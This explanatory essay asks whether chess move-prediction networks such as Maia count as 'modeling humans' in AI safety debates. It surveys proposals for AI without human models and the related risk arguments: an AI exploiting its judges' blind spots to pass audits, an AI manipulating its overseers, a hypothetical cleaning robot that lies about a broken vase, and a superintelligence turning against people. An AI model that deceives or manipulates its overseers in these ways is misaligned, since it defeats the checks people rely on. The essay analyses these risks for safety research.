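# Does Predicting Human Chess Moves Count as Modeling Humans for AI Safety?

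## What a move predictor does and what "modeling humans" could mean

A move predictor is a neural network that takes a chess position, and usually the two players' ratings, and estimates the probability that a person will play each legal move. Suppose White threatens to win a bishop, an ordinary club player has the black pieces, and the network gives a total probability of 30% to replies that leave the bishop where White can take it. This amounts to predicting that about 30% of club players will overlook the threat. The question is whether making such predictions counts as modeling people.

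Whether a chess move predictor models humans has practical importance for some AI safety researchers. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued for more work on powerful AI that contains no human models, partly because a system that can infer people's mistakes could manipulate them more easily. In the broadest sense, a human model is any part of an AI system that represents how people behave, judge or think. The dispute is over how much the term should cover. Chess is a convenient test case because a move predictor anticipates human mistakes but has no information about people beyond their games.

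The network outputs only a list of moves with probabilities, so the word "overlook" goes beyond its output. To get the 30% from that list, someone has to decide which moves fail to meet the threat, usually with the help of a strong chess program, and add up their probabilities. The game record doesn't show whether a player who then loses the bishop missed the threat, saw it and judged it harmless, or let go of the mouse on the wrong square.

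### Ratings

Chess players measure strength with a rating, commonly an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, the physicist who devised the system. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. If one player's rating is D points above the other's, the stronger player's expected score in a game between them is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. For a lead of 400 points this gives 1 / (1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. After each game the system shifts both ratings in proportion to the gap between the actual and the expected score, so a heavy favorite gains little by winning and pays a good deal for losing.

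Most amateurs have ratings between 1000 and 2000, and the world's best players are above 2500 or 2600, according to *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016). These figures are a rough guide, since a rating compares players only within the pool that produced it. On Lichess, a free website whose public game records supply much of the data for this research, the mean rating was 1525 in 2020. A single number also omits detail, since two players rated 1500 may have quite different weaknesses, one in the endgame and the other in defense. Anderson and colleagues accept this loss of detail because ratings predict results so well.

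### Engines and predictors

A chess engine is a program that looks for the strongest move. Classical engines such as the open-source Stockfish follow what *On the Effect of Cheating in Chess* (2026) calls the minimax paradigm. The program builds a tree of moves and replies, scores the final positions, and works backwards, assuming that each side always chooses what is best for itself. Alpha–beta pruning skips branches that cannot change the answer. Leela Chess Zero, another open-source engine, became strong by playing against itself, without learning from human games. It combines a neural network with a different kind of tree search.

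In their standard form, both engines search as if the opponent were as strong as they are, so they recommend the same move even when the actual opponent is rated 1200.

A chess engine looks for the move that should be played. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) introduced Maia, a family of networks that instead predict the moves of human players at a given strength. In the position with the threatened bishop, an engine returns a move that saves the bishop, whoever is playing. A move predictor returns probabilities for the possible moves, and these can change with the player's rating. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of Maia to compare the moves predicted at different ratings, keeping the position and the network the same.

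### Imitation training

Researchers build a predictor by imitation training, adjusting a network until it reproduces recorded human actions, with no reward for winning. *Chessformer* (2026) describes the task as predicting the move a player actually made, given a position from a real game and both players' ratings. For each position, the network outputs a probability for each move. The training program then computes a loss, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the move played. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.36 for a probability of 0.70, 1.20 for 0.30, and 4.61 for 0.01. The calculation is the same for good and bad moves. The program changes the network's internal numbers slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over many millions of positions.

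This loss pushes the probabilities toward real frequencies. Suppose 1,000 players reached the same position, 300 of them made the same blunder, and the other 700 played the same good move. The network's average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when it gives the blunder a probability of 0.30. The average rises to 0.93 if it gives the blunder 0.05, and to 0.79 if it gives 0.60.

For a position that thousands of people have faced, a program could estimate the probability of each move by counting how often people played it. But most positions in real games occur only once, as CSSLab (2020), the University of Toronto group behind Maia, points out. The network therefore has to use what it learned from other positions, and the disagreement about human models is largely about what it learned.

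Predictors are usually scored by move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the predictor's most probable move is the one the person played. This is a crude measure of how well a predictor models people. If players choose the good move 70% of the time and blunder 30% of the time, a network that predicts exactly those probabilities still counts as wrong every time a player blunders.

### Six abilities

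People who say that a system "models humans" may have quite different abilities in mind. At least six are worth separating.

1. Predicting typical behavior. White has just captured a knight, Black can take back, and nearly everyone does. A predictor that puts most of its probability on the recapture has this ability, and so does a table of how often players recapture.

2. Predicting errors. This takes a standard of correct play as well as a forecast. McIlroy-Young and colleagues count a move as a blunder if it lowers the player's chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points, as estimated from Stockfish's evaluation. For positions that recur often, they trained networks on a question close to the one about the bishop: did more than 10% of the players who reached this position blunder in it? Anderson and colleagues took their standard from endgames with at most six pieces, which computers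 have solved completely, so that an error is any move that worsens the result under perfect play. Some of the features they use to forecast errors are very plain, such as the number of legal moves and how many of those are blunders. Nothing in them refers to what a player sees or thinks.

3. Recognizing or imitating one person. Given a few hundred of a player's games, a program might predict that this player, unlike others of the same rating, will push the pawns in front of the king. Or it might pick the player out from a set of games with the names removed. Microsoft's *The human side of AI for chess* treats individual prediction as a further step beyond prediction by skill level.

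4. Representing the mental process behind a choice. Two players lose a bishop to the same two-move combination. One never considered the capture that starts it, while the other saw the capture and stopped calculating a move too early. A predictor may give both the same probability of error and be right about both. A process model, which states the mental steps behind a choice, would have to tell them apart, for instance by estimating how many moves ahead each player looks. Errors that resemble a novice's do not settle the matter. Jiao and colleagues note that a simulated learner can make such errors without having the knowledge, or the gaps in knowledge, of the learner it stands in for.

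5. Choosing actions that exploit the predictions. Let White choose between a quiet move with an expected score of 0.50 and the threat against the bishop, which yields 0.45 if Black answers well and 0.95 if Black does not. An engine that assumes the best reply compares 0.50 with 0.45 and plays the quiet move. A program that uses the predictor's 30% computes 0.7 × 0.45 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.60 and makes the threat. Human players do this too. A grandmaster can "think psychologically" and steer for positions that a particular opponent will find hard, writes titotal, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, an essay on playing Stockfish with extra pieces. Anderson and colleagues mention a milder form, speculative play, in which a player picks, from moves that all draw against perfect defense, the one that gives the opponent the most chances to go wrong. In each case the prediction is only one ingredient.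 The aim of winning, and a way of comparing moves, have to come from somewhere else.

6. Influencing beliefs or choices outside the task. Under the rules, a chess player acts on the opponent only by moving pieces, but advice, flattery and lies are also ways of changing what someone does. In the first game of *Deception Chess* (2023), the player facing the engine Komodo 12 had three human advisers, one honest and two deceptive, whose roles were assigned at random and in private. A deceptive adviser has to judge which explanation the player will believe, and a record of moves holds very little about that. The same would go for a program that talked an opponent into resigning a drawn game.

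A system can have some of these abilities without the others. A network trained only to flag positions where people blunder may be unable to predict the move they will play. A program could learn to set traps by trial and error against human opponents without explicitly predicting their moves. One ability may also make another easier to add. Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, describes a version of Leela that starts with pieces missing and was trained using a model of aggregated human play. Gillen suggests that it could, in principle, analyze one opponent's past games to build a more accurate model of that person's likely mistakes.

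### A narrow sketch or a small model

A move predictor can be viewed as a narrow statistical description of human play or as a small but real model of human thinking and weakness. Few people have argued for either view in print when writing about chess, so both have to be reconstructed, mostly from statements about other subjects.

One argument for the narrow sketch is that a predictor needs very little. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a system built from n-gram models, which estimate the next move from counts of short move sequences, with players sorted into seven skill groups. Hardly anyone would call a table of counts a theory of how chess players think. A neural network generalizes much better, but a defender of the narrow sketch can argue that the difference is one of degree, because the network has learned only which features of a board go with which moves. The essay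 *Chess bots do not have goals* lends some support by arguing that training on chess gives a network no reason to represent the outside world, since neurons spent on real-world context would not help it choose valid moves. The essay is about whether chess programs want to win in any sense that would carry over to the real world, not about models of humans, but its reasoning transfers fairly directly. If knowledge of fatigue, vanity or trust does not lower the loss, training has no tendency to produce it. The defender can add that the same procedure would run unchanged on the games of a weak computer program, where there would be no people to model.

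Supporters of the opposite view can reply that what a network learns depends on its data, which here are human decisions. Kumar and Garrabrant use "human models" to include imitation of human "cognition or behaviour" even where nobody is trying to capture human preferences, and on a literal reading a move predictor qualifies. The stronger argument concerns mistakes. CSSLab reasons that if weak play were just good play with random blunders mixed in, no model could capture the style of weak players, because random blunders are impossible to predict. A network that can predict which blunder a player of a given rating will make has therefore found some regularity in how people go wrong. For example, players may miss a bishop's long backward move more often than a short forward one. The network stores this pattern as a relation between squares and probabilities, but it is a fact about human attention,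 and a perfect player would not show it.

The two sides could agree on every detail of that example and still disagree about what to call it. A defender of the sketch would say that a correlation between the position and the moves people choose is not a model of a person, because it leaves out whatever in the person produces the correlation. A defender of the small model would answer that plenty of useful knowledge about people has this form, including much of what a salesman or a card player knows. The disagreement is partly about purpose. Someone who wants to know whether the network represents human thought has reason to look inside it and compare its workings with those of players. A safety researcher worried about manipulation may care less about the inner workings than about what another program could do with the predictions, and whether any of that would still work outside chess.

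## Proposals to build AI that does not model people

Several AI safety researchers have described powerful AI that would know little or nothing about people. Their proposals set different limits, and a chess move predictor would be acceptable under some but not others. The most detailed argument for this approach is *Thoughts on Human Models*, by Kumar, who worked at the AI company DeepMind, and Garrabrant, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety. They want more work on designs without human models, alongside the many that depend on them, but they don't call for a ban on human models and say their arguments are not decisive. They think a project should decide early whether to model people, because it should do so very well or not at all.

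Kumar and Garrabrant's definition of human modeling first covers AI that learns what people want from evidence such as stated preferences, observed behavior or approval. It then covers AI that imitates people for other purposes, which includes a move predictor. They remark that such imitation usually serves to satisfy human preferences in the end, and their leading example is a network that predicts whether people would approve of a described outcome. That is very different from a network that predicts whether a 1500-rated player will take a pawn.

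Kumar and Garrabrant also suggest changing what AI learns from. They think a system trained in computer-generated virtual worlds is much less likely to develop human models than one trained on text and video made by people. By this test, a chess engine trained through self-play, on games against itself, is safer than a network trained on Lichess games, although both are trained only on chess. Whether the difference matters depends on the danger in question, and most of the six they list require more than the ability to predict moves.

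### Auditing a transit system

Engineers who have built a powerful AI and want it to design mass transit for a new city might first run it on invented data. The designs might look sensible and come with supporting arguments and figures. Kumar and Garrabrant would trust this result more if the AI had learned only about transit. An AI that has also learned about people may produce designs that suit the engineers' judgment, including its blind spots, and the engineers have only that judgment to check the designs with. They need an independent audit by a judge whose weaknesses the AI has not learned to fit.

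Suppose, for example, that the AI produces 100 designs, 10 of them good, and the engineers approve 9 of the good ones. If they also approve 10% of the 90 bad designs, 9 bad ones pass too, and half of the approved designs are good. Now suppose the AI has learned what the engineers like, and 80% of its bad designs look good to them. Then 72 bad designs pass along with the 9 good ones, so only about 11% of the approved designs are good, barely more than the 10% before review.

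The general rule is

odds after approval = odds before approval × (share of good designs approved / share of bad designs approved)

In the first case, the odds go from 1:9 to 1:1, because the engineers are nine times as likely to approve a good design as a bad one. In the second case, they go from 1:9 to 1:8. If the engineers approved 90% of both kinds, their approval would not change the odds.

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that leaving out human models doesn't remove the problem entirely. Engineers who reject a flawed design will usually fix the system and try again, which favors whatever gets past them. With the AI that knows only transit, a single attempt ends in an approved bad design 9% of the time, rising to 50% if the engineers keep asking for new designs until one passes. With the AI that has learned their tastes, the figures are 72% and 89%. Kumar and Garrabrant expect selection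 by repeated attempts to be weaker than optimization inside the system, because the latter happens far more often.

The audit problem arises when a system can predict its judges' errors and some process favors outputs the judges will accept. A move predictor meets the first condition for chess. It doesn't meet the second, because researchers score it on how well it predicts moves in games it has not seen, not on whether anyone approves of its output. But the second condition is easy to add. For example, a training app could show a 1500-rated player the moves that players of that rating are most likely to choose. Many of these moves, including some blunders, would convince the player because they are the ones such a player tends to pick. The player's approval would then lose most of its value as a check on the app's advice, even though nothing in the app has the goal of deceiving anyone. Stockfish's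 evaluation would still be a good check. The problem would affect only people judging chess moves, because the predictor fits only the errors people make in chess.

Critics of the essay doubted that audits deserve so much weight. They argued that an AI whose designs suit human preferences must already hold some information about those preferences, so a fully independent audit was never possible. That point is fair, but the calculation depends on how well the system fits the judges' mistakes. A system can know that passengers dislike long waits without knowing what a tired engineer overlooks.

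### Bugs that involve people

The next three dangers come from programming mistakes. A system's behavior depends on the information it has, and a bug changes that dependence in ways nobody intended. Kumar and Garrabrant would rather have the bug in a system with information about puzzles than in one with information about what people want.

One such bug reverses the sign of an objective based on human values. A system meant to satisfy people would then pursue the opposite, which could be far worse than a malfunctioning puzzle solver. OpenAI had a small accident of this kind while training a language model on human ratings. A code change reversed the sign of the reward, and because raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write nothing else. This danger arises only when the objective refers to what people value, and none of the six abilities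 separated earlier supplies such an objective. A move predictor doesn't have one either. Reversing the sign of its training loss would produce a useless but harmless network that gives almost no probability to the moves people play.

Manipulation is the danger most often cited. A system with a good psychological model of its overseers could predict their mistakes, which loopholes they might miss, and how they would respond to different behavior. Kumar and Garrabrant call human modeling "very close to human manipulation in design space," meaning that a small change to a system that models humans could yield one that manipulates them. *HumanLLM* (2026) introduces a language model trained to simulate human cognitive patterns, including irrational biases. It also warns that such a model is better equipped for social engineering, and advises against using it for automated negotiation or political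 messaging.

A skeptical reader of *Thoughts on Human Models* thought it sounded like magical thinking to worry that a harmless model is too close to a dangerous one. The reader asked whether police should drop a simple statistical model that predicts which crimes will be solved because it is too close to one that plans the perfect crime. This objection is convincing for a chess network on its own, because manipulation requires a way of reaching people, a goal that manipulation would serve, and knowledge of how people respond to words or incentives, and the network has none of these. But HumanLLM already writes persuasive text and has learned people's biases outside any game, so it is much closer to meeting these requirements.

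If an AI represents human values accurately and works to satisfy them, an outsider can gain by threatening to harm what it values. Critics objected that any actor with goals can be threatened, whether or not it has a bug. They also thought a system that couldn't be threatened through human values would be worse, because it wouldn't care about those values. A chess move predictor has no goals that a third party could threaten.

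### Simulated people and unexpected agents

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "mind crime" for the mistreatment of beings that exist only inside a computation. Kumar and Garrabrant worry that a detailed enough model of a person might share whatever makes people matter morally. This danger would require a very strong form of the ability to represent mental processes. It is an open question whether move predictors reproduce any of a player's thinking. But even a predictor that calculated a few moves ahead would be doing what the chess engine Stockfish does, and calculation alone is not a sign that something can suffer.

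The last danger is that a system built to predict people, who pursue goals, might develop a part that pursues its own goals. Kumar and Garrabrant think human modeling raises this risk only slightly. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even a very advanced imitator of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They reason that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, so a system that did would be a very poor imitation of a person.

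Cohen and Hutter then address six arguments to the contrary, including one they trace to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI. According to this argument, very good prediction may require choosing what to think about. Those choices serve the goal of accuracy, and most goals are easier to reach with control over the world, so the part of the system that makes the choices will seek control. Cohen and Hutter reject the final step. They argue that everything this part has ever affected lies inside the computation that produces the prediction. A model in which its influence is limited to that computation fits all its past experience, and is simpler than one in which its choices also affect the outside world through the computer's hardware. It therefore has no reason to look for ways to affect anything else.

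If the reasoning holds for a system that imitates everything people do, it holds more easily for a network that outputs only a list of chess moves. However, it covers only dangers that arise within the predictor, not spoiled audits or people misusing the predictions.

### A whitelist of simple models

Yudkowsky's own proposal allows some human models. His *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained mathematics and AI alignment, uses "genie" for an advanced AI that carries out limited tasks for its user. The genie is "behaviorist" if its designers keep it from modeling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. Such an AI could still be extremely good with material objects and technology, which might be enough for some achievements that change the course of history.

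The approved class of models would have to be clearly safe, meaning that no model in it is itself a thinking being. The designers would also need a reliable way to detect every time the AI tries to model a human or anything humans have partly affected. They might allow a more detailed model of the programmers' intentions, but not one good enough for the AI to manipulate the programmers.

Yudkowsky doesn't discuss move predictors, but a present-day chess network seems a natural candidate for the whitelist. It is not a thinking being on any ordinary view, it contains nothing about the programmers, and if it is a separate program with fixed internal numbers, the designers can see each time the AI consults it. Approving "chess move predictors" as a category would be riskier because the phrase sets no limit on how detailed the model can be, so a complete simulation of a grandmaster's brain would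 also fit. A sensible whitelist would name particular networks, or cap their size and inputs.

Someone would also have to monitor the AI. Arbital describes a hypothetical AI that tries to set up a new area of human modeling every second. A person checking each attempt would make 86,400 decisions a day.

A commenter on the same page doubts that the restriction is worth the loss of usefulness, and would be shocked if developers accepted that loss for the sake of safety. The commenter also finds it hard to imagine a system that its makers can control until it starts thinking about people. In the commenter's view, a bug like that would suggest something deeply wrong, which would probably cause trouble in some other way. This is a serious objection to relying on the restriction alone, but a weaker one to using it as an extra precaution, since a system with a hidden fault will do less harm if it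 can't predict its overseers.

### STEM AI and hidden facts

Evan Hubinger, another safety researcher, has analyzed a stricter proposal called STEM AI, after science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in these fields and use transparency tools, which show part of what happens inside a network, to make sure it considers nothing else. Without complex models of human behavior, the system would be much less able to trick people. The training data could presumably include the rules of chess as a mathematical problem, but not millions of human games labeled with the players' ratings.

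Hubinger doesn't regard this as a complete solution. A powerful enough STEM system might still have goals that conflict with people's. It might also stay within its own field but build other models that don't. Because its safety depends on not modeling people, it can't help with the problem of making AI serve them. It could even produce technology that makes it easier to build other advanced AI before anyone knows how to make such AI safe.

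Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has worked on training AI to answer honestly, raises another objection, which is that he expects hidden facts about people to leak. He considered hiding them because a network trained to answer questions might learn to predict what a human would say instead of giving the answer its own information supports. If the network had little information about humans, predicting them would be harder, and honest answers might be easier to learn. But objects that people make carry information about how people think, and training a system to answer people's questions may give it enough to work out how they see the world. He calls it "security through obscurity" to depend on keeping a fixed set of facts from an increasingly capable system. He would rather have methods that work even when the AI can model people well.

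Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even abstract puzzles contain information about whoever designed them. Chess records contain much more, because every blunder in them is evidence about human attention. In Christiano's view, leaving such records out of the training data delays a system from learning to model people, and the length of the delay depends on how much else the system can learn from.

### The argument from ease of checking

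Garrabrant later came to favor a different reason for avoiding human models, which he explained in a February 2021 conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI* (Bensinger, 2021) is the edited transcript. Garrabrant still thought that modeling people was close to manipulating them, but he now meant that someone inspecting the system would find it hard to tell the two apart. He guessed that with twenty years of real effort, researchers might learn to distinguish an AI that is thinking about physics from one that is thinking about people. But he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI that is trying to manipulate its overseer from one that is dealing with the overseer legitimately.

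He therefore wanted to forbid the AI from thinking about people at all, while accepting that much of this thinking is harmless. The tasks still allowed only have to include enough useful work, such as designing better transistors or scanning technology. He gave a moderate probability that systems without human models are significantly easier to make safe, and a small but real probability that they could do enough to save the world.

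Shah agreed that oversight gets harder as a task comes closer to manipulation, but he was more optimistic about overseeing such systems. He also proposed rating human modeling on a scale from 0 to 10 instead of treating it as all or nothing. He thought a system's rating depends mainly on its task, and much less on whether people give feedback during training. He would rate transistor design low even with human trainers, and sales and marketing high whatever the training method.

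Garrabrant pressed Shah on the role of human trainers. Some safety methods have people judge an AI's reasoning as well as its conclusions. One is iterated amplification, Christiano's method of repeatedly training an AI to learn from human experts who have AI helpers. Garrabrant argued that judgments about reasoning bring in a lot of information about the judges, even if the subject is physics. Shah came to agree during the conversation. He guessed that such feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten, a figure he said he had made up, but add perhaps 1% to a marketing system.

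When a listener asked how anyone could build an AI that doesn't model humans, Garrabrant's first example was a program that plays Go, which can become very strong through self-play without any human games. In chess, Leela Chess Zero learned to win by playing itself, while Maia learned to predict people's moves from human games. The difference lies in the task rather than the game, as Shah's view implies.

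Maia's place on Shah's scale is less clear. Nearly everything it learns beyond the rules of chess concerns what people do, so it would score close to 10 if the scale measured the share of its knowledge that is about people. But it would score very low on the total amount of that knowledge, far below a language model that has read millions of conversations and also knows a lot of chemistry. The two measures usually rise together in Shah's examples. The total amount, along with the range of situations it covers, seems the better guide to the risk of manipulation.

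A commenter under the transcript, annxhe, came closest to raising the chess case by asking whether there could be a "narrow simulation," an AI with only a limited understanding of people. annxhe gave two examples. The first system understands social life only as well as a five-year-old but can do physical tasks of any complexity. The second gets along well in one culture but has a poor model of another and can't adapt. A chess move predictor is narrower than either, because its knowledge of people covers a single activity.

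Shah also doubted that keeping AI ignorant of people would remain safe as systems improved. He mostly accepted the case for STEM AI when the system was only somewhat smarter than humans. But he thought a vastly smarter one with its own goals might want more resources, start studying the outside world, quickly learn about people and then act against them. A move predictor shows no sign of developing this way, since its training rewards only matching recorded moves. Still, Shah's point weakens the case for any rule based only on what a system knows today.

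### Should the rule exclude a chess predictor?

Garrabrant already accepts that the rule will exclude harmless systems, so a chess predictor's harmlessness is not by itself an objection to the rule. The case for an exception depends on whether the exception would make the rule harder to enforce.

Predicting human moves with a separate chess network does not count as modeling humans for AI safety. An inspector can confirm from the program's design that it handles only positions, ratings and move probabilities, without interpreting the network's internals. The network also doesn't interact with an overseer, so the problem of telling honest interaction from manipulation doesn't arise.

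The argument is much stronger for a large general system that has learned to predict chess players along with many other things. An inspector who finds activity related to people then has to decide whether the system is predicting a chess player's mistakes or the inspector's own. At Arbital's rate of one attempt at human modeling per second, the system would make 86,400 attempts a day. If all of these were harmless chess predictions, a test that wrongly flags 1% of harmless attempts would raise 864 false alarms a day, and a single real attempt at manipulation would be easy to miss among them. If the system obeyed a complete ban on modeling people, it would make none of these attempts, and any alarm would deserve attention. For such a system, it makes sense to exclude even harmless prediction, or to move it into a separate program that the general system can't alter.

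A complete ban would also be hard to enforce because it is unclear what an inspector should look for. In the conversation, Garrabrant spoke of mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. When a listener, Donald Hobson, objected that this was too low a bar, Garrabrant replied that he had not meant it as the test for human modeling, and that nobody had yet invented the concept he wanted. Chess shows part of the problem. Players' ratings vary from game to game, so researchers can test whether a network's internal activity reveals them. But people's tendency to overlook certain kinds of moves is much the same in every game, so researchers have no variation to test against unless they train the network again in a world where people have different weaknesses. They could train a second network to extract such facts from the first, but the second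 might learn the facts itself and report those.

Some critics argued that almost any useful concept reflects the people who devised it, so only something like fundamental physics would be free of human models. A defender of the approach replied that the goal is to avoid particular hazards, not to be independent of humans, so a definition that permits only physics is wrong. This is also the best reason in the debate for exempting chess predictors, since those hazards mostly don't apply to them.

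Christiano has questioned the premise that nobody can draw a clear line around manipulation. In a 2022 comment on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, he imagines an AI that breaks a valuable vase while cleaning someone's house. It can report the accident, clean up silently, make a feeble attempt to hide the evidence, or buy an identical vase and tell elaborate lies. The owner would rate silent cleanup below reporting, and the feeble cover-up lower still. The elaborate deception would get the best rating, because the owner would never find out. The highly rated behaviors therefore form two groups, honest reporting and successful deception, with poorly rated behavior between them. If that pattern is general, it doesn't matter much exactly where someone draws the line between honest and deceptive conduct, and a system could learn to tell them apart fairly quickly.

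Christiano's picture of a gap between good communication and manipulative persuasion conflicts directly with the view, common among defenders of Garrabrant's position, that one shades into the other. He offers it as an intuition and says he can't define the gap formally. One reader asked whether the two groups would still be separate if an AI had many more than four options, and this remains the picture's weak point. If the gap is real, the case for excluding all human models is much weaker. If persuasion is a continuum, a broad ban is still attractive for general systems, but that gives no reason to shut down a separate chess network.

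### Restricting goals instead of knowledge

Some more recent proposals let the system keep its knowledge of people but restrict its goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues for a "Scientist AI," a general system with no goals of its own. It does not present imitating people as a safe alternative, because people pursue goals and some with power have done serious damage. A human-like mind with immense abilities might therefore be just as dangerous as an AI trained to pursue goals directly. Cohen and Hutter conclude nearly the opposite. They expect a good imitator to inherit human limits, including the fact that no person has ever controlled everyone else, while the proponents of Scientist AI expect greater abilities to remove those limits.

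Neither side's argument applies much to a move predictor, which imitates one kind of decision. Greater ability would only make its probabilities more accurate, so a better predictor of weak players would still predict weak play.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* develops the Scientist AI idea into a formal argument. Its predictor would estimate how likely statements are to be true, given the evidence, and could forecast what people and other agents will do without having aims of its own. It is essential that training never use the effects of a prediction as a reward. A network rewarded for what happens after its forecasts could learn to make forecasts that change events, but scoring it only on accuracy against a fixed record doesn't reward this. Under further assumptions about training, the paper concludes that a dangerous predictor is unlikely to emerge, because it would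 have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions.

Maia's training meets the condition about rewards because the network's predictions don't change the record of a finished game. This approach would allow predicting human errors, even in great detail. But the guarantee covers only dangers that arise within the predictor. Someone could still build the predictor into a system that does pursue goals, such as a chess program that uses a move predictor to decide which trap to set.

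## Maia: predicting what players of a given strength will do

Before Maia, chess websites usually made opponents for weaker players by taking a strong engine and limiting how far ahead it could search. The engine loses more games, but it doesn't play like a person. McIlroy-Young and colleagues compared 15 versions of Stockfish, each with a different search limit, with the moves people played on Lichess. The versions chose the same move as the person 33% to 41% of the time. All of them matched strong players better than weak ones. The versions that searched furthest were the best predictors of almost everyone, and even for 1100-rated players they did better than versions close to the players' own strength.

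They also tested eight versions of Leela, saved at different stages of its self-play training. The best matched 46% of moves, but no version suited a particular level of player. One matched 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. A weakened engine's mistakes are not the ones that people of a given strength tend to make.

### The nine networks of 2020

The first Maia used the design of Leela's neural network but learned from human games on Lichess. McIlroy-Young and colleagues sorted the games into nine rating bands, from 1100 to 1900, and trained a separate network on 12 million games from each. They left out the tree search because even a small search lowered accuracy in predicting human moves by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving the network the last six moves by each side raised accuracy by about 3 points.

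The researchers tested the networks on about 500,000 positions from new games in each rating band. They skipped the first five moves by each side, which players often know by heart, and moves made with under 30 seconds left. Each network was most accurate on players rated close to those it had learned from. The 1100 network did best on the 1200 band (50.8%), the 1500 network on the 1700 band (52.2%), and the 1900 network on its own band (52.9%). Even the lowest accuracy, 46% for the 1900 network on 1100-rated players, equaled Leela's best.

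The same project trained separate networks to predict whether a player's next move would be a blunder. Half of the test positions were followed by a blunder, so guessing would score 50%. The best network scored 67.7% from the board alone, and 71.7% when it also had information such as the players' ratings and Stockfish's evaluation. For positions that many people had faced, a network predicted with 76.9% accuracy whether more than a tenth of those players had blundered. McIlroy-Young and colleagues suggest that this task may be easier because grouping many people's decisions reduces noise.

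These scores would look less impressive in an ordinary game, where most moves are not blunders. Suppose 10% of moves are blunders, and the network is right 72% of the time both when a blunder follows and when it doesn't. In 1,000 positions, it would flag 72 of the 100 where a blunder follows, but also 252 of the other 900. Only 22% of the flagged positions would lead to a blunder. That is more than twice the usual rate, which is useful to someone looking for opportunities, but far too low to reliably predict when a particular person will blunder.

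### Maia-2: one network for all ratings

Nine networks trained separately can give inconsistent predictions across rating levels. They might predict that 1300-rated players will find the right move, 1400-rated players will miss it, and 1500-rated players will find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes the position and both players' ratings, sorted into 11 groups.

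Each rating group has its own list of numbers, which the network learns during training. The network turns the board into a set of patterns, then uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each pattern influences the others. The rating group's list is used in this second step, so the network can treat the same pattern differently at different ratings. For example, a distant threat could affect the predicted move much more for a player rated 1900 than for one rated 1100.

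Maia-2 learned from 169 million games. It predicted players' moves with 53.25% accuracy, averaged over three broad skill levels, compared with 51.39% for the best of the nine older networks. Its predictions were also more consistent across ratings. The probability it gave to the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of a large sample of positions, compared with 1% for the nine older networks.

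A perfect predictor would not reach 100% on this measure, because people don't always improve steadily. Anderson and colleagues found some common endgame positions in which stronger players blunder more often than weaker ones.

Maia-2's predictions also depend much more on the rating of the player to move than on the opponent's. Changing the player's rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, compared with at most 6% for the opponent's rating.

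### Maia-3: squares, ratings and recent positions

*Chessformer*, published in May 2026, introduced Maia-3. *Matilda* (2026), which describes a system built on Maia-3, calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves so far.

Maia-3 treats the board as 64 separate squares. For each square, it receives 12 numbers showing which of the 12 kinds of piece, if any, stands there, and 12 more for each of the previous seven positions. These are followed by two lists of 128 numbers that represent the players' ratings. This makes 8 × 12 + 2 × 128 = 352 numbers per square.

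The rating lists work differently from Maia-2's groups. During training, the network learns one list for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and it mixes them to represent any rating k in between:

list for k = (1 − k/5000) × weak list + (k/5000) × strong list

A 1500-rated player gets a mix of 70% weak and 30% strong, and a 1510-rated player gets almost the same mix. Maia-2 instead treats players rated 1500 and 1599 identically but puts a 1600-rated player in the next group.

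Eight layers of the network then pass information between the squares. How much one square receives from another depends on the pieces and the geometry of the board. For example, a rook's square can receive information mainly from the squares a rook's move away. The network then produces a 64-by-64 grid of scores, one for every pair of starting square and destination, with extra scores for pawns that reach the last rank and become another piece. It turns these scores into probabilities.

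Maia-3's developers trained it on fast Lichess games played between January 2023 and July 2025. Mid-level players played most of them, so the developers resampled the data to give every skill level equal weight.

They tested it on 884,049 positions that Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) collected in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* for an earlier predictor called Allie. Allie predicts each move from all the moves before it, much as a language model predicts the words in a sentence. Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model that received each game as text, and the first Maia, using whichever of its nine networks was closest to the player's rating.

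| Predictor | Internal numbers set by training | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | 57.1% |
| Allie with tree search | 355 million | 55.9% |
| Allie | 355 million | 55.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | 52.0% |
| First Maia (nine networks) | 92 million | 51.6% |

Each result has a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points, so the differences are not due to chance. Maia-3 correctly predicts about 48,600 more of these moves than the first Maia. GPT-3.5's score is striking because, as far as Zhang and colleagues know, nobody specifically trained it to play chess. A general language model can evidently learn a fair amount about how people play from game records in its training text.

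Some of Maia-3's advantage comes from using earlier positions. In a smaller version with 5 million parameters, accuracy rose from 54.0% when the model was given only the current position to 55.4% when it was also given the previous seven. Going back 31 positions brought no further gain.

### What 57.1% accuracy means

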